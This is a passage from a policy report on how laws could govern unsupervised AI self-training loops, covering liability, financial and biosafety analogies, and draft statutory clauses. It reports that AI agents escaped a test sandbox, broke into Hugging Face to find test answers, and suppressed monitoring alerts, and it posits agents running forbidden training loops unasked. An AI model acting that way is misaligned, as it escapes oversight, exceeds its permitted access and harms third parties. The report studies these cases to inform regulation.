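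Any of these links can fail. Six students may share one account, and the payment details may identify only the laboratory's administrator. A provider may delete its login records after a few months. A researcher who owns the server can erase it in minutes.

Account names can also point to the wrong person. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. An investigator who relied on the credentials alone might have suspected their rightful owners. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI later found agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A law that requires operators to keep logs should therefore also require them to store them where the agent can't alter them.

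### What the defendant must have known

Under strict liability, the prosecution or plaintiff doesn't have to prove anything about the defendant's state of mind. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a person can be negligent about something they never thought about. A knowledge requirement is the most demanding of the three, since it requires proof that the defendant was aware of the relevant facts.

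The choice matters most for loops that nobody asked for. The table gives versions of the earlier example of an engineer who asks an agent to improve a customer-service model by Monday and goes home. In each version, the agent runs a forbidden training loop over the weekend.

| What happened | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer told the agent to run the loop unattended | Liable | Liable | Liable |
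| The engineer saw an alert on Saturday about repeated training runs and ignored it | Liable | Liable | Liable if the alert made the facts clear, or if the engineer deliberately avoided finding out |
| The agent had permission to launch training, and the engineer never thought about it | Liable | Probably liable, if agents often did this | Not liable |
| The agent escaped from a locked environment through a flaw that nobody knew about | Liable, unless the offence requires the engineer to have "operated" the loop | Probably not liable | Not liable |

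Strict liability makes cases easiest to prove, but American courts are reluctant to combine it with long prison sentences. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man faced up to ten years in prison for possessing an unregistered machine gun. The statute did not mention knowledge or intent, but the Supreme Court required proof that he knew the gun had the features that made it a machine gun, partly because the penalty was severe. A court could well read a similar requirement into a ban on training loops with a 20-year sentence. Strict liability is more realistic for offenses punished by modest fines.

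Whether the engineer in the third row was negligent depends on how likely the loop was and how easily the engineer could have prevented it. American judges sometimes express this as a comparison, in which leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose removing the agent's permission to launch training takes ten minutes and costs $20, while an unwanted loop would waste $6,200 of someone else's chip time. Leaving the permission in place is then careless if such loops happen on more than about one weekend in 310. This comparison leaves out any harm the successor might do, which is much harder to estimate.

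A knowledge requirement raises a further problem for companies. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, but an AI agent is not an employee. If an agent records "started training run 14" in a log that nobody opens, courts will have to decide whether the company knew about the run.

### From the researcher to the maker of the model

A researcher who deliberately leaves the loop unattended is the easiest person to prosecute under an activity-based ban, because they chose the model, gave the instruction and decided not to check the results. Under the developer-based laws, there is normally no offence to prosecute, even if the logs are clear.

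**The university** may be responsible for what its employees do. American employers are generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, and federal criminal law applies a similar principle to organisations when the employee meant, at least in part, to benefit them. These rules would often cover a professor's research project. Whether they cover a student's private project on the university's server is less clear, since most students are not employees. The university might still be negligent if it let anyone run training agents on its chips without rules, though a state university may be immune from some lawsuits.

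**The compute provider** has a strong defence, because it rents the same chips to thousands of customers and fine-tuning is an ordinary use for them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their services as anyone else could. A compute provider could make a similar argument, but that argument would be much weaker if a regulator had warned it about a particular customer and it kept the job running. A legislature that wants more from providers would have to impose a separate duty on them, such as checking customers' identities.

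Moonshot, the maker of K2.5, would fall outside a ban on operating loops, but someone harmed by the improved model might try to sue Moonshot for negligence. A lineage test would help at the start of that case by indicating whether the model descends from K2.5. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is difficult to determine who is responsible for a fine-tuned model's harmful output without knowing which model it was built from.

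But knowing which model the copy came from doesn't show who caused the fault. Because the original K2.5 weights are public, an investigator can give the same task to the original and to the modified copy. If only the copy behaves dangerously, the loop probably introduced the problem. If the original does too, the plaintiff has some evidence against Moonshot. Moonshot could still answer that the researcher chose to run the loop unattended, or dispute the American court's jurisdiction.

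These rules may change. One of the California bills from December 2026 that Attorney General Rob Bonta supports concerns developer liability, according to White.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, limits a user's ability to defend a civil case by blaming an agent that started training unasked. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

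The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, but it cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

AB 316 applies to everyone from a model's developer to its user. If the researcher's loop produced a model that damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue both the researcher, who modified and used K2.5, and Moonshot, which developed it. Neither could avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted independently.

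However, the law removes a defence without making anyone liable. The committee said that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case and that defendants may still present evidence to rebut it. Business groups had worried that the bill might exclude evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, but the committee read the bill as allowing it. The engineer could therefore still argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to start a training loop.

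AB 316 would do little to enforce a ban on autonomous training. It concerns harm to a plaintiff, and a loop can break the ban without harming anybody. It also doesn't help a prosecutor who has to prove that an engineer knew about the loop. If the agent acted alone, that is evidence that the engineer didn't know. A legislature that wants to hold people responsible for loops that agents start has to write that into the offence, for example by requiring anyone who gives an agent access to chips to take reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised training.

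### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach is the best-documented case so far of a company's agents causing serious trouble that nobody had asked for, though it wasn't a training loop. OpenAI was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. KQED reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to look for them.

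Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's complaint alleges activity by about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer data sets.

The authorities did not have to search for the company involved, because OpenAI announced the incident itself on July 21. Two weeks later, in the State attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), several states asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

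California alleges in the complaint that OpenAI lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. The company allegedly admitted this figure to the state's investigators, but had told the public about only 27 cases. This history is directly relevant to what the company knew, because it is much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape after dozens of them.

California sued two OpenAI entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so it doesn't have to identify the employee who started the test. It also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted or expected an attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The company allegedly knew that the safeguards were missing, which its people could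 see, rather than what the agents would do next. Drafters of a ban on autonomous training could likewise make it an offence to knowingly give an agent access to training chips without the required controls.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

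The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. SB 53 covers companies like OpenAI but fits the case poorly. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, apart from some cases in which a model deceives its developer and catastrophic risk rises materially.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both entities, the total would be only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it works, which would matter far more to the company than the fine.

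A similar case against an individual would be much harder to build. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices, so it might not apply to an academic researcher with a downloaded model. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, but the researcher has probably never made public promises about safety. The researcher would have no security team or file of earlier incidents, and might have no logs by the time a request to preserve them arrived.

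If the researcher's agent had broken into Hugging Face, the company's records might still have led investigators to a rented server and then to an account holder. A training loop that never leaves its server has no victim, so nobody else would have a record of it.

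## How have activity-based rules worked in finance and biology?

Financial regulators use both activity-based and entity-based rules, and economists have worked out when each is suitable. In pathogen research, US oversight depends largely on who funds the work. China created a specific offence for implanting gene-edited embryos only after a scientist went to prison for a related crime. Authorities in all three fields could learn of the conduct because it involved other people, such as customers, funders or patients, whereas a training loop may involve only its operator.

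### When financial regulators target the activity

Technology companies now offer payments and loans that once came mainly from banks, and banks have asked for "same activity, same regulation". Restoy (2021) examines that demand in *Fintech regulation*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. In Restoy's terms, an activity-based rule applies to every institution that offers a given service, while an entity-based rule applies to institutions that hold a particular licence, such as a banking licence.

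The two kinds of rule would have the same effect if every firm did only one regulated activity. They differ when a firm combines activities in a way that creates a risk neither has alone. Banks are the standard example. A company that lends only its shareholders' money may lose it but has no depositors who can rush to withdraw their savings, and a company that keeps all its deposits in cash can repay everyone. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money for up to 30 years. If enough depositors want their money at once, the bank has to sell its loans at a loss, and it may fail even though most borrowers are still paying.

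Separate rules for deposits and loans would not address this danger. Bank regulators therefore examine the whole group's balance sheet and require enough capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) for everything the bank does.

Restoy thinks activity-based rules can be enough for consumer protection and money laundering. A hidden fee costs the customer the same whether a bank or a payment app charges it. Competition and protection against technical failures need both activity-based and entity-based rules, because a company may use its dominance in one market to harm rivals in another, and one broken computer system can stop several services. Restoy concludes that large technology companies need more entity-based rules, although the banks had asked for more activity-based ones.

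In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) classify rules by what they constrain. A limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house is activity-based, because the regulator considers only lending when setting it. If the limit is 80%, a lender can lend up to $400,000 on a $500,000 house, regardless of its other business. The limit is still activity-based if it applies only to banks, though risky lending may then move to other lenders. A capital requirement is entity-based because it constrains one part of a firm's balance sheet relative to another.

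Under this definition, a law requiring five AI companies to get human approval for each training run would be activity-based, even though it is developer-based in who it covers. Becker's proposed cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to self-improvement would be entity-based, because compliance depends on what the company does with the rest of its chips.

Regulators' labels can be misleading. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, calls its approach to investment funds activity-based, but Borio and colleagues point out that key parts of fund regulation are entity-based, such as the requirement that a fund hold enough assets it can sell quickly.

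They recommend an activity-based rule when the activity can fail even if the firms that perform it are healthy, and when a regulator can constrain it without considering the rest of the firm. An entity-based rule is better when the main danger is that the firm itself fails. Regulators can also use both, as they do when they limit mortgages and require banks to hold capital.

For autonomous training, the equivalent test is whether a training loop would be dangerous if its operator did nothing else. If so, an activity-based rule fits. If the danger arises only when a company combines the loop with vast computing power and unreleased models, a company-based rule like Ball and Ramakrishnan's fits better. This test is much harder to apply than the one for banks, because regulators have a long history of bank failures to study, but nobody has yet seen automated AI research run out of control.

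A diagram by the IMF (2014) shows how each approach can fail when business moves. If a rule covers one type of firm, the activity can move to another type, and if it covers one activity, firms can switch to another that it leaves out. An AI company could avoid a developer-based rule by having a small start-up run its training loop, and an activity-based rule by letting its models rewrite the software around them instead of their parameters.

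Activity-based rules are also easier to enforce in finance than in AI training. Firms that offer payments or loans typically need a licence, and they have customers who can complain. Money-laundering rules require firms to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions, so the firms do much of the detection. For a training loop, the closest equivalent to these firms is the company that rents out the chips, but that company can't easily tell an unapproved loop from ordinary fine-tuning.

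### The Financial Stability Oversight Council changes its mind

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can act against either a company or an activity, and it has repeatedly changed which approach it prefers. Congress created the council in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the main financial regulators.

The Council can designate a company that isn't a bank, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Council can also recommend that existing regulators tighten their rules on an activity, but they don't have to comply.

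At first the Council used its power to designate companies, choosing four in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. Designation pushed GE Capital to become smaller and safer. It sold most of its business and persuaded the Council to release it in 2016. A court overturned MetLife's designation the same year. By January 2020 no such company was still designated, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Davis Polk Discusses FSOC's Shift to an Activities-Based Approach* (2020).

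In December 2019 the Council adopted what it called an activities-based approach. It would first work with existing regulators to address a risk, and would consider designating a company only if those regulators could not or did not address it. Before designating a company, it would also compare the costs and benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into serious trouble.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council dropped all three conditions in November 2023. Its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) explains that waiting for other regulators would stop the Council from acting in time. It cites an estimate by two former chairs of the Council and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve that designation under the 2019 process would take at least six years. Many commenters on the change cited AIG, whose regulators had not identified or dealt with the risk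 it posed before it failed in the crisis.

The Council also worried that publishing an estimate of a company's chance of financial distress could cause that distress, because investors might rush to withdraw their money. It considered cost-benefit analysis of little use because crises are hard to predict. Still, it did not put designation first, and said that industry-wide rules may suit risks from widespread activities, while action against a company may be better when the financial system depends on a few firms.

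In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose changing its guidance again, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would largely restore the 2019 approach. It would also let the Council notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask for a written plan by a set date. This might shorten the wait, but the regulator could still decline to act. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other advocacy groups joined, objects that the proposal would make it harder to designate risky firms. In July the Council was still working on the final version, the U.S. Treasury reported.

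| Guidance | What the Council tries first | What counts as a threat | Cost-benefit test before designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Designation of companies | Significant damage to the wider economy | No |
| 2019 | Action on activities by existing regulators | Severe damage to the wider economy | Yes |
| 2023 | Whichever suits the risk | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support economic activity | No |
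| 2026 proposal | Action on activities by existing regulators | Severe damage to the wider economy | Yes |

These changes had less effect than one would expect from the arguments about them. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) covers December 2019 to July 2024. The committee on designations did not meet in that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Financial Stability Oversight Council explained that it had not identified any company to designate. The auditors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks, and suggested changing the charter.

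The audit period includes the first six months after the 2023 guidance took effect, so removing the conditions didn't quickly lead the Council to resume designations. It is hard to tell whether the 2019 approach made the financial system less safe, because the Council might not have designated anyone under different guidance either.

The Council's experience is only partly relevant to AI, because its "activities-based approach" asks other regulators to write or enforce rules and prohibits nothing itself. Finance already has many such rules, while an AI agency that wanted to deal with activities first would mostly have to write its own. The delay is more relevant. If the estimate of six years is roughly right, a similar process would be too slow to be useful for AI, where the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

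Congress also let the Council decide which of the two powers to use first, so the Council could reverse the order in 2019 and 2023 and propose to reverse it again in 2026. If a legislature gives an AI agency power over both companies and conduct, and cares which power the agency uses first, the statute should specify the order.

### Pathogen research and federal money

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it gains new or stronger abilities. Governments worry most about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In the United States, oversight of this work has mainly been a condition of federal funding. The rules therefore apply to institutions that take federal money, but govern only particular kinds of research at those institutions. A laboratory with only private funding could do the same work without being subject to the rules.

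A stricter federal policy from 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and institutions with federal funding had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days, until early September, to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Agencies were to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*.

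The pause therefore came before the detailed policy. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, a statement by NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that the order's term for the paused research is poorly defined and can cover a broad range of experiments. Laboratories that wanted to comply had to guess which projects to stop. AI researchers could face the same problem under the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

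A funding condition is nevertheless easier to enforce than a criminal ban in some ways, because the government can stop paying without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Funding also gives the government influence abroad. The order ends federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in others with too little oversight, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). But a foreign laboratory that doesn't need American money can continue such research.

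The order also calls for a strategy to govern, limit and track some research that has no federal funding. In *The Executive Order that Brings Private Bioresearch Under Federal Oversight* (2025), Advarra expects that this could require a biosafety committee to review any genetic engineering of human, animal or plant pathogens, including in private laboratories. Advarra sells research services and has an interest in such reviews. A strategy isn't yet a legal duty. A president can attach conditions to grants but usually needs a statute to impose new duties on a private laboratory, so the order asks for a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers.

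Since 2002, federal law has required anyone who possesses a pathogen or toxin on an official list to register with the government, with limited exemptions. This includes private laboratories, whoever funds their work. Unregistered possession can be a crime. The rule works because the list names physical materials, which a laboratory has to obtain, store and account for. A government could list dangerous AI models just as easily, but anyone can copy a published model in a few hours without a supplier or a storage facility.

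A funding condition would have almost the opposite coverage to SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it would apply to a university researcher who ran a training loop with a federal grant. It would not apply to the two-person laboratory or to a frontier company that paid for its own research. This is the main limit on the comparison with biology, because the federal government pays for a large share of American research on pathogens, while private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development.

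This approach still has some appeal for universities. A researcher who applies for a grant must describe the project before it starts, so a reviewer can ask who will approve each new model. The university has a reason to enforce the answer because it could lose funding. These checks would not catch a researcher who lied on the application or paid the loop's $6,200 bill privately.

### The He Jiankui case

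In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter their DNA when they were embryos, to try to make them immune to HIV. Human germline editing is controversial partly because the children can pass the changes on to their own children.

He Jiankui evaded oversight until after the twins were born, and the authorities' inspections did not uncover the project. Clinical trial documents posted before the announcement suggested that the researchers were implanting edited embryos, according to Advisory Board (2020). He Jiankui also gave an interview to the Associated Press and presented the work at a conference in Hong Kong. The team had edited 16 embryos and used 11 of them in six attempts before the twins were conceived, so patients and medical staff must have taken part for some time. Chinese investigators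 later concluded that He Jiankui had deliberately evaded supervision and ethical review, as Straube reports.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. By then a third gene-edited baby had been born. The court sentenced one colleague to two years and another to 18 months, suspended, according to Kazinform's *Three jailed in China's 'gene-edited babies' trial*. All three pleaded guilty.

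The court convicted them of illegal medical practice, a charge that applied only because none of them was a qualified doctor. Chinese bioethicists writing for The Hastings Center called it "ridiculous" to reduce the case to this offence. The team had also broken rules on gene editing and medical ethics, but those breaches were not crimes in China, so a qualified doctor who had done the same thing would have been much harder to convict.

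Chemistry World reports that the court also found that the three had knowingly broken the country's regulations. Their attempt to avoid ethical review probably made this easier to prove. An approval requirement for training loops could help prosecutors in the same way, because an operator who deliberately evades it can hardly claim not to have known about it.

China later added an offence to its criminal code. According to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*, it covers implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos into a human or animal body, and implanting edited or cloned animal embryos into a human body. The offence depends on the conduct, so it applies whether or not the person is a doctor.

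The offence as quoted applies when someone implants an altered embryo, so a scientist who edits embryos that never leave the laboratory does not commit it. This is narrower than the ban on all alteration of the human genome that BioEdge's headline suggests. The drafters chose a step that is easy to describe, is hard to take by accident and comes before a child is born. The nearest equivalent in autonomous training is the moment when a successor takes over, which the "middle" draft uses. But implantation needs a patient and a clinic, while an AI agent can replace one model with another in seconds without anyone noticing.

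The Chinese legislature also had an advantage that AI legislators lack, because it could describe conduct that had already happened and that almost everyone condemned. The offence came too late to protect the three children, though. Waiting for a similar case in AI would make an offence easier to draft, but would be a mistake if the first case did serious damage.

Edited embryos leave better evidence than training loops do. A birth normally leaves medical records, the parents know about the treatment, and a genetic test can look for the edits years later. A model's weights don't show whether a person approved the training. The most important evidence in He Jiankui's case, though, was his own announcement. Investigators concluded that he wanted fame and fortune, but someone running a prohibited training loop may not want fame and so may not announce it.

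## Can the two kinds of rule be combined, and what would that cost researchers?

A legislature can combine the two kinds of rule in at least four ways. It can ban autonomous training only for large developers, ban it for everyone above a minimum size, require a licence with an exception for research, or allow it but impose a developer's duties on anyone who does it. Depending on the approach, the university researcher who improves Kimi K2.5 over a weekend could face anything from no added burden to months of waiting.

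### Four clauses and four operators

The "middle" draft would forbid the closed loops that the operators below all run, because new models replace old ones without approval from anyone who can explain the changes.

- A frontier company with $20 billion in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP spends 10²⁵ FLOP a year on closed loops.
- A start-up with no revenue spends 10²⁴ FLOP on improving a downloaded model, which costs about $1.4 million in chip time.
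- The university researcher runs 20 cycles on K2.5, with 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and a bill of $6,200.
- A hobbyist leaves an agent running for a month on a home computer, where a small open-weight model fine-tunes itself. At 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, this takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A large-developer ban could read, "A large frontier developer shall not operate a closed loop, or pay another person to operate one for it." The payment clause would stop a company from hiring a start-up to run its loop but not from buying the start-up's model afterwards, so a careful drafter would also cover such purchases. Becker's SB 27 takes a similar but milder approach, limiting the pace of self-improvement at about five companies.

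A ban with a floor binds everyone but exempts small loops: "No person shall knowingly operate a closed loop that uses more than 10²³ FLOP in a year, or that starts from a model on the regulator's list of models capable of autonomous AI research." That much compute costs about $140,000 in chip time, so the researcher could run the weekend loop 22 times a year without exceeding the floor. But ten friends might each stay below the floor while working on one project. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed this by defining a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

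The list in this clause is a capability floor, and someone has to test models to compile it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, now before Congress, could supply some of the results. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it would have federal evaluators test, before a frontier model is released, whether it can conduct AI research autonomously. Evaluators could download and test open-weight models without the maker's help. But if they listed K2.5, the researcher's loop would become illegal at any size, as would the loops of every other group that used the model. The law would need a notice period before each listing took effect.

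Testing every model would also be expensive. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion article in Transformer, agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute should be the first filter. It argues that without this filter, every start-up would have to pay for evaluations that only the largest companies can easily afford. The article acknowledges that some dangerous models may fall below a compute threshold. It suggests also covering models that are about as capable as those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did, but calls this "a bit of a fudge".

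A licensing rule with no minimum threshold could read: "No person shall knowingly operate a closed loop without a licence. A research project needs no licence if the operator registers it, keeps its logs for two years and does not sell or publish the resulting models." The exemption depends on the project, so both a hobbyist and a university could use it, but a start-up that wants to sell its model could not.

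An activity trigger places duties on anyone who carries out an activity, without forbidding the activity itself. Such a clause could read: "A person who operates a closed loop is a covered developer until two years after the last cycle. A covered developer shall register, keep logs and report serious incidents." American securities law works in a similar way, since anyone in the business of trading securities for others becomes a broker and must normally register as one. The clause also resembles the hybrid law that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, except that its trigger is conduct instead of compute.

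The drafters of an activity trigger would have to decide who counts as the "person". If the university does, one student's loop could place duties on every AI project on campus for two years. Limiting the duties to the laboratory would avoid this, but a company might then argue that its research team is a laboratory.

| | Frontier company | Start-up | University researcher | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
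| Large-developer ban | Covered; must stop the loop or have a qualified person approve takeovers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban with a floor | Covered; must stop or approve takeovers | Covered; must stop or approve takeovers | Not covered, unless K2.5 is on the list | Not covered, unless the small model is on the list |
| Licensing rule | Covered; needs a licence | Covered; needs a licence | Covered; must register, keep logs and withhold the model | Covered; same as the researcher |
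| Activity trigger | Covered; must register, keep logs and report incidents | Covered; same duties | Covered; same duties, perhaps for the whole university | Covered; same duties |
| Who could check | Auditors inside the company, and its staff | The company that rents out the chips, or an inspector with a tip | The university's research office, or a funder | Almost nobody |

The bottom row applies to all four designs, because the evidence depends more on the operator than on the clause. A floor does allow one useful check, on customers' identities. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. A law with a floor of 10²³ FLOP could apply the same requirement at that level. The operator would then have to identify the start-up when it placed its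 order, but not the researcher.

A licensing law could also have minimum thresholds. It might exempt loops that use less than 10²¹ FLOP a year, require registration between 10²¹ and 10²³, and require a licence only above that. The hobbyist running a month-long loop would then have no duties, the researcher would register, and the start-up would apply for a licence. The regulator would lose little by exempting the hobbyist, since it would rarely have caught them anyway.

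### What academics and open-source developers said about SB 1047

Many academics and open-source developers feared that SB 1047 would reduce the supply of models they could use. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would hold developers responsible for misuse they couldn't predict. She expected this to make developers more cautious about releasing models, which would most hurt students and academics, who can't afford to train large models themselves. Li also thought that requiring developers to be able to shut models down would discourage people from building on open ones.

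Jeremy Howard, in *What policymakers need to know about AI* (2024), wanted legislators to regulate the deployment of AI systems and leave the release of models alone. A set of weights does nothing until someone runs it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce made the related argument that liability should rest with the user who intends harm, and that developers couldn't foresee or block every harmful use.

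Legislators responded partly by changing how the bill treated fine-tuning. In an early version, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. In June 2024 the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations, and in August the legislature added a minimum cost of $10 million. A researcher with a small budget would not have had a developer's duties under any of these versions.

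The committee itself doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of so many modified copies. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as many. The comparison shows that compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes behaviour, but not that so little training could make a model a better AI researcher, which is what matters for a closed loop.

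The committee gave an assurance that downloaded copies would contain no "kill switch", but worry about liability still gave companies a reason to keep their weights private. Academics were also divided over the bill. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers, publicly supported it.

None of the four clauses makes the publisher of a model responsible for other people's loops, so Li's main objection applies to them only weakly. The clauses regulate what people do with models, which is closer to what Howard asked for. But every clause except the large-developer ban shifts some of the burden from model makers, where SB 1047 would have placed it, to model users, including academics.

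In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom raised the opposite concern, that SB 1047 did not protect against risks from small developers. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, the sponsor of SB 53 responded by requiring transparency reports from all frontier developers, not only large ones. This change was narrow and would not cover the three smaller operators in the table, because none of them has trained a model large enough to make it a frontier developer.

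A committee also added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' risk assessments of internal use from the public, the California Assembly reports. A combined rule would face similar pressure, so its sponsors should expect its revenue threshold to rise and its exemptions to grow before it passes.

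### The objections of 2026

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of more capable systems. It also says a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks, because China would not stop.

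The argument about lost benefits is strong against a pause on advanced AI development, because a pause would stop supervised research too. It is weaker against the four clauses, because they all let a company train more capable models if someone who understands the changes approves each takeover. The risks of self-improvement are also less clearly speculative than those of superintelligence, since companies already report how much of their research is done by AI.

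How much approval would slow American companies relative to Chinese rivals depends on how long it takes. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese rival by three months, needs three months to develop each generation, and then spends a week on approval that its rival skips. If the two are otherwise equally fast, the lead lasts 13 generations, or three and a half years. If AI shortens development to four weeks, the lead lasts only 15 months. ITIF's concern therefore grows as AI speeds up development, which is also when supporters of a limit most want one.

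The industry is divided. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both SB 27 and AB 1, the bill to strengthen SB 53, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the two bills urgent. These are personal views, not company positions. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 now because self-improvement seems so close, but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI safety firm, spoke at the launch of SB 27. According to The San Francisco Focal, Adler said that using AI to train new AI accelerates both the technology and its dangers.

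A rule that applies to everyone can also burden people it was not meant for. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill to regulate the use of AI in important decisions, including hiring. It defined a decision so broadly that a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. The bill exempted small businesses, but many other companies would have had to answer technical questions that even AI experts find difficult. A ban on closed loops could have the same effect if its definition covered ordinary software that retrains itself, such as a spam filter.

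Defenders of a large-developer ban reply that small loops may pose little risk, because a small operator lacks the chips for large-scale research. But the ban could change who runs the loops. Researchers at a covered company could leave, raise $1.4 million and run the start-up's loop on a downloaded model. If the best open-weight models are only a few months behind, they would lose little model quality but a great deal of computing power. Auditors would also have no access to their work. A ban with a floor reduces the incentive to leave, because the start-up's loop would be illegal too.

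### What registration costs researchers

A researcher can avoid all four clauses by supervising the loop. For the 20 cycles on K2.5, approving each run adds about a day. Most academics could accept that delay, but those who study unsupervised loops, for instance to see whether a model's flaws grow from one generation to the next, can't supervise them. These researchers most need a research exemption, and their results would help a regulator judge how dangerous closed loops are. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar mentions no such exemption.

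The best evidence on the burden of registration comes from the 2002 law on dangerous pathogens. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues studied papers on anthrax and Ebola. After 2002, the number of papers and authors grew, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But the money spent per published paper rose roughly two- to fivefold, and scientists left the field faster than in a comparison field.

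Some of that increase may have come from the surge in funding after the anthrax letters of 2001, because newly funded research takes years to produce papers. Pathogen laboratories also need guards, locks and background checks. An AI researcher who only had to register a project and keep its logs would face much lower costs.

US drug law is a less encouraging example, since an exemption for researchers can be slow enough to deter them from using it. Possessing a drug in Schedule I, the most restricted class, is a federal crime, but scientists can register to study one. In 2017 the National Academies concluded that cannabis's Schedule I classification and other regulatory barriers were impeding research on it.

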